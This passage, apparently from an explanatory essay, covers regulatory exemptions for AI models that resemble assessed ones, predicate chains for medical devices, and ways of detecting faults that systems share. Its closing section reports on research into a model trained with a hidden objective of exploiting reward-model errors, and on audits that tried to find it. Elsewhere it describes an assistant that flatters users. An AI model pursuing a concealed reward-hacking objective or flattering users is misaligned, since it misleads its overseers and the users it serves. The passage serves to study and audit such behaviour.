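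If only Opus needs full evaluations, covering four risks takes four of them, instead of 12 for all three models. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Some could run at the same time, but they would all need the same specialists. Few people can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and an evaluation of Haiku that repeats what they learned from Opus uses time they could spend on a model with new abilities. The chapter itself says that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk.

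In this example, the reference model, Opus, has also been through the full assessment, including testing by outside evaluators. This makes the comparison better founded than an ordinary regression oracle, which can be a record of how a program behaved when nobody had ever checked that program. If the assessment of Opus was sound and Haiku is weaker in every relevant way, the conclusion about Haiku is reasonable.

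The *Position Statement* from interface, a European policy think tank, recommends outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. The Code also has an exemption for failed searches, and gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable search, but it also exempts similar models.

### References without a full assessment

A model released before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference without a completed assessment under the Code. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of advanced models then on the EU market, so all three meet the date condition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. One of them could therefore be the reference for a newer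 model before it has to comply itself. This exemption matters less each month, because a new model must score no higher than its reference, and today's leading models are far ahead of those three.

No clause directly settles whether a model accepted by resemblance can become the reference for the next. The more natural reading is that it can't, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment. If a similar model's reference loses its status, one option under the chapter is for the developer to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that the similar model hadn't completed all of it.

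A developer could argue otherwise. The chapter requires the full assessment before any covered model goes on the market, and the exemption from outside evaluation is one of the rules for carrying out that assessment. On that view, a similar model completes the full process by going through a shorter version of it. But the chapter is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favors the stricter reading. The AI Office can issue guidance on the Code, which could settle the question.

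### How small differences add up

The answer decides whether scores can creep up from release to release, as Anthropic's sandbox rates could. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and a regulator accepts any successor that scores at most 2 percentage points higher than its reference. (The Code sets no such figure.) These are the highest scores that would pass:

| Release | Each compared with the last | All compared with the first |
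|---|---|---|
| First successor | 42% | 42% |
| Fifth | 50% | 42% |
| Tenth | 60% | 42% |

With a tolerance of *t* points, *n* chained comparisons allow a total rise of *nt*, here 20 points. Comparing each release with the first model allows a rise of only *t*, or 2 points, however many releases there are. Every comparison in the chain is accurate, and the tenth model is close to the ninth, but nobody has assessed a model that scores near 60%.

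Twenty points is the maximum change over ten releases, and the actual change may be smaller. If each release were equally likely to move 2 points up or down, the typical distance from the start after ten releases would be 2√10, or about 6 points. But abilities rarely change at random, because developers are trying to raise them. A full assessment at every fifth release would limit the rise between assessments to 8 points, because at most four models in a row could pass by comparison.

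As in the sandbox test, a small difference can fall within the margin of error. If two models each attempt 500 tasks and solve about 40%, that margin is about 6 points, treating the two runs as independent. A developer that ignored any gap within the margin would in effect be allowing a 6-point tolerance, and a smaller, cheaper benchmark, whose margin is wider, would make the test easier to pass. To guard against this, the chapter requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error. The developer could, for example, accept the new model only if it scored at least 6 points *below* the reference.

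Comparing every release with the first model stops the drift but doesn't correct a mistake in the first assessment. Such assessments sometimes change, as Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5 did. If a reference model loses its safe status, the developer has six months under the Code to find another reference or bring the similar model under all the usual duties. A serious incident involving the reference can also require the developer to update its report on the similar model within a reasonable time.

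### Anthropic's threshold for a separate analysis

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has a comparable rule. It requires the company to publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analyzed publicly.

This exemption concerns only a published analysis, not testing. Anthropic also issues a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover every publicly deployed model and include evaluations of its abilities and alignment. A model released just after a report's cutoff date could go about seven months before a report covers it, because reports can be six months apart and the cutoff may fall up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes system cards, which the policy treats as separate documents.

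Under the current rule, each published analysis can raise the standard against which later models are compared. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Because Opus 4.5 was a fixed reference, a series of small improvements would eventually have triggered a report. The regular reports limit the drift under the current rule because they cover each public model again, although Anthropic may analyze similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment part of the August report concentrates on Mythos 5 and a "Model 2", and the section on other models is about a page long.

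A developer can also compare its model with a competitor's. Anthropic's policy allows a "marginal risk" argument that a model adds little danger given what other companies' models already do. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small. At the July meeting that CADE describes, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If two companies each used the other's model as a reference, the risk from both could gradually rise, as it can over one company's chain of releases.

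### Substantial equivalence for medical devices

American regulators have used a rule of this kind for medical devices since 1976. Under a process called 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer can market a device by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most clearances involve no clinical trial.

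The law does allow chains here, because a device cleared by comparison can serve as the next predicate. The chains lead back to devices on sale before May 28, 1976, most of which the government had never systematically reviewed. The Code's exception for models released before July 2025 resembles this starting point.

At the FDA's request, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government, reviewed the clearance process. Its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that clearance generally shows that a device resembles another, not that it is safe and effective. The committee thought clearance could show no more than that as long as any previously cleared device could serve as the standard. It didn't claim that cleared devices already in use were unsafe. It recommended replacing the process, but the FDA kept it.

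The ASR XL, a hip implant with a metal ball moving in a metal cup, shows how long a chain of equivalence claims can become. It was made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy. In a 2013 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its chain back through 95 devices over more than five decades. The chain included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy recalled the ASR implants in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients with the XL version needed another operation within five years. In 2016 the FDA began to require full premarket approval, based on evidence about the device itself, for hips of this type.

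Most AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have also reached the market through 510(k) clearance. In a 2023 article in The Lancet Digital Health, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger examined the predicates of such devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate with no AI component. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, so the clearance of a program that detects one condition could trace back to software that did something else. Few recalls seemed to involve the AI itself, which is some reassurance, but a fault can lead to a recall only after someone notices it.

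Software makers also want to keep updating a device after clearance, for example by retraining it on new data. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for such changes in advance, so the manufacturer needn't apply again for each one. If another manufacturer later uses that device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This prevents drift through one device's updates, but drift can still accumulate from one predicate to the next, because the second product can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it.

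## What lets these methods detect behavior that is wrong

To find a fault that the old and new versions share, a tester needs independent evidence of what the system should do. This evidence can come from other programs, a written requirement, or a person who knows what the system is for. Each source adds an assumption, which is unavoidable because a system's behavior alone can't show whether that behavior is intended.

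### The rest of the codebase

The easiest evidence to get about a piece of code is the code around it. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) looked for bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, two operating systems whose programmers had written down few of the rules they followed.

Some bugs are contradictions in the code. One Linux driver checks whether a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) is empty. If it is, the driver prints an error message using the data the pointer should lead to, which crashes the system. A tool can report this without knowing what the driver does, because the check is useful only if the pointer can be empty, and in that case using its data is an error. Checks for contradictory or redundant uses of pointers found 205 bugs in one Linux release, with 40 false alarms.

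Code can break many rules without contradicting itself, so Engler and colleagues also looked for rules that the code usually follows. Their tool starts from a template such as "lock L protects variable V", where a lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. It tries the template on every pair of lock and variable, counts the places that follow the rule, and treats the exceptions as possible bugs. In a made-up example, a program holds the lock for three of its four uses of variable *a* but only one of its three uses of variable *b*. The unprotected use of *a* is probably a bug, and *b* probably doesn't need the lock.

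To rank the exceptions, the tool gives each rule a score. If a rule could apply in n places and e of them follow it, the score is

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is usually 0.9. The score is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds 90%:

| Places that follow the rule | z |
|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 95 of 100 | 1.7 |
| 3 of 4 | −1.0 |
| 1 of 3 | −3.3 |

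The one exception among 1,000 goes to the top of the list. A person reads down it and stops when false alarms become too common.

One of the checkers looked for functions whose results programmers nearly always test for failure, and reported the places where the test was missing. It found 195 bugs in the two systems, with 37 false alarms. Of these bugs, 116 involved functions that the researchers hadn't known could fail.

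The method assumes that most of the code is right. Engler and colleagues would drop the rule about *b* because "Programmers are usually right." Suppose a retail chain has 100 programs that apply the ten-item promotion. If 95 correctly use "at least 10", the tool reports the five that use "more than 10". If 95 use "more than 10", the score is the same, and the tool reports the five correct programs as bugs. If all 100 use "more than 10", the tool has no exceptions to report.

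Programmers copy code, so a mistake can become common without many people making it. Engler and colleagues found five drivers that failed to release the same lock, all with the same pasted lines, and one pointer mistake pasted into 20 places. In a commercial system, they found four places that checked whether a function had failed, although it could no longer fail. An early version could fail, and programmers who wrote later code had taken the old checks as the correct way to use the function.

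### Programs written separately

A pseudo-oracle is a program that another team writes for the same job, so it provides evidence from outside the codebase. With three or more programs for the same job, the tester can accept the majority answer. This assumes that the teams make different mistakes. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

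Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

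Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. A shared course doesn't explain the overlap, because the common faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson also don't blame the requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others. They conclude only that combining programs may improve reliability less than the theory predicts.

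*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with programs written by AI. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

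Voting still cut the average number of failed tests by about two thirds, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of all possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, although the worst single program had 10,469. So voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but left about 419 failures that many programs apparently shared.

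Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the model. Even the best pair of models was only 97% reliable, slightly below the strongest model alone at 98%.

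Models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but checking one against another is less likely to reveal the mistakes that remain.

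The overlap can be large enough to make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

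### Disagreement as a sign of a bug

If several programs are likely to share a bug, the minority's answer may be better. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in TrickCatcher, a tool that finds bugs in programs that already pass their tests. In one example, a program should check whether three numbers are 5, 5 and 7 in any order, but it only checks whether they add up to 17, so it accepts 5, 4 and 8.

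TrickCatcher gives an LLM the requirement and the program under test and asks it to repair any bugs, instead of using separately written programs. The tool repeats this to get several versions and discards those that fail the existing tests. The LLM also writes a script that generates valid inputs, and TrickCatcher runs every remaining version on them.

The LLM is given the original program, so its versions may contain the same bug. TrickCatcher therefore ignores every version that agrees with the original and takes the most common of the remaining answers as correct. Suppose seven of ten versions of the shop's code keep "more than 10" and three use "at least 10". A majority vote would accept a ten-item order with no discount, while TrickCatcher would take 10% off as the correct answer and report a bug.

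On buggy C++ programs written by people, TrickCatcher with ten versions reached 70% precision and 29% recall. A rival method, which took a majority vote among programs that an LLM had written from the requirement alone, reached 61% and 16%. The two methods also produce inputs differently, but changing only the rule for choosing the answer, from the majority to the dissenters, raised precision from 48% to 59% and recall from 16% to 22%. These results come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. On a set of programs written by AI, replacing it with DeepSeek-V3 raised precision from 83% to 90% and recall from 37% to 44%.

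TrickCatcher relies on the assumption that a version that differs from the original is more likely to have fixed a bug than added one. This is less plausible when the original is correct. On correct programs, the tool's false alarms rose from 2.6 per 100 inputs with two versions to 5.0 with ten, because each extra version can add a new mistake. With majority voting, false alarms from wrong answers fell from 14.0 to 1.7 as the number of versions rose, although invalid inputs caused about 26 more. A tester who expects few bugs therefore has more reason to trust the majority.

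### Stated requirements

Code written by someone else is still only indirect evidence of what the shop wants. A requirement states this directly, and an LLM can turn it into an oracle without seeing the code.

Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tried this with ten real bugs from Lang, a library of Java utilities. They compared the faulty and repaired code, described the intended behavior in everyday language, and wrote a reference oracle for it. Five models then wrote their own oracles from the description, with only names and formats added so that the code would compile. The researchers measured how often each model's oracle agreed with the reference and how often it agreed with the program:

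| Model | Agreement with the requirement | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B (nine bugs) | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models agreed more with the requirement than with the program, by about 2 to 3 percentage points. These gaps are large relative to the maximum possible gap of 4.2 points, since the reference oracle and the program gave different results in only 4.2% of cases. DeepSeek's gap of 3.0 points means that its oracle matched the requirement in at least 72% of those cases, if each bug counts equally.

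The oracles would still raise many false alarms. DeepSeek's oracles disagreed with the program in 14.1% of cases, but the program was wrong in only 4.2%, so at least 70% of their alarms would have been false. A developer would have to check every alarm against the requirement.

Ten bugs from one library are too few to show how well this works elsewhere, and Ma and Eisty call the study a pilot. The requirements were also unusually helpful, because the researchers wrote them after seeing each repair and knew which detail mattered. If the shop's manager had written the requirement before anyone found the bug, it might have said only "bulk orders". An oracle based on a requirement relies on the writer having covered the case in question and on the model understanding the requirement as the writer did.

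Testers can also apply expectations to existing tests. The tool LLMProphet looks for recorded assertions that don't fit the expected behavior, which could expose a fault-enforcing test such as "ten items, no discount". How much such a check can find depends on where the expectation comes from. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiments on Java assertions, models recognized fewer correct assertions when given faulty code, so a checker that relies on the code may accept assertions that enforce its faults.

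### Human review of mined rules

People can supply an unwritten requirement if a tool shows them the right case. An earlier miner by Ammons and colleagues could learn the rule for copying and pasting only after an expert removed faulty traces by hand. *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis*, which Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues published in 2003, describes a way to reduce this work.

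Concept analysis groups objects by the attributes they share. Here the objects are traces, and the attributes are the steps each trace takes through an automaton. Each group, called a concept, contains all the traces that share a certain set of steps. Larger groups contain smaller ones whose traces share more steps. For the network server, one group might contain every trace that opens a socket, and a smaller group inside it might contain every trace that also closes the socket.

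A tool called Cable shows these groups to a person, who can label a whole group as correct or faulty. If a group contains both correct and faulty traces, the person moves to the smaller groups inside it. On average, this took less than a third as many decisions as judging every trace, and in one case it took 28 instead of 224.

The saving depends on the attributes separating right from wrong. The 2,000 orders from the faulty discount code include 100 of each size from 1 to 20. If the only attribute is whether the customer got a discount, 1,000 orders fall into the group without one, of which 900 are correct and the 100 ten-item orders are wrong. A reviewer who approves the group after looking at a three-item order also approves the 100 wrong ones. Adding order size as an attribute would put the ten-item orders in their own group, where an employee who knows the promotion could reject them.

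### Published specifications for AI models

For AI models, a developer's published specification can serve as the stated requirement. The essay assistant and its successor both praise bad essays, so comparing their replies doesn't reveal that the praise is wrong. OpenAI's Model Spec includes an instruction not to flatter users. An evaluator who checks each reply against that instruction would count the praise as a violation in both models.

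The evaluator has to assume that the document accurately describes what the developer wants, and that the prompts and the judge are good enough to reveal a violation. Coverage is one weak point, since OpenAI's test had fewer than three prompts per clause. A model that breaks a clause in 10% of relevant situations would pass three independent prompts 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). OpenAI can also weaken the standard by changing the document to fit the model without any other reason to prefer the new behavior, because the document then becomes a record of what the model does.

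The judge is often another language model, which may share the errors of the model it judges. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

For example, suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right, a weaker model gets 70 right, and both are right on 65. They are both wrong on 15, and if they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the judge marks nine wrong answers as correct because they match its own. The weaker model then scores 74 instead of 70. At the same 60% rate, a stronger model that gets 90 right, 76 of them in common with the judge, scores only about 80, because the judge rejects its 14 right answers to questions the judge got wrong.

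A judge that applies a written clause has more guidance than one that answers from memory, so its errors may be smaller. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring these errors for each pair of judge and model against known answers, which here would come from people grading a sample of the replies.

### Models with a planted objective

A specification lets an evaluator judge behavior that a test brings out. Finding a hidden objective is harder, because an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or the method missed it. Researchers can test the method by planting an objective themselves and checking whether the method finds it, much as testers insert faults in mutation testing.

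In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models and not just a list of habits.

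Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it could examine the model's internal activity and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. With so few teams, this is weak evidence about how much each kind of access matters, but it is consistent with the proof that behavior alone leaves many objectives possible.

Four attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three succeeded, but even if the teams had been a random sample with equal access, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the result covers only one planted objective.

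For a model whose objectives nobody planted, the value of a clean audit depends on how likely the audit was to find a bad objective if there was one. Suppose an evaluator thinks at the start that there is a 10% chance of one, and the audit never raises a false alarm:

| Chance that the audit finds a bad objective | Chance of one remaining after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
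| 20% | 8.2% |
| 0% | 10% |

Planted objectives can supply the number in the left column only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones. In this experiment, an auditor could search the training data for documents that described the reward models' errors. An objective that emerges by accident may leave no such documents. The chocolate in the recipes was also odd enough to attract attention, whereas an assistant that praises essays a little too warmly may seem polite. Some natural objectives could be easier to find than this one, but nobody can measure the difference without natural cases where the answer is known.

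The researchers also knew in advance that the planted objective was unwanted. An auditor who concludes that a real assistant has the objective of pleasing its users would still have to decide whether that is a fault, using the developer's specification or someone's judgment of what the assistant is for.
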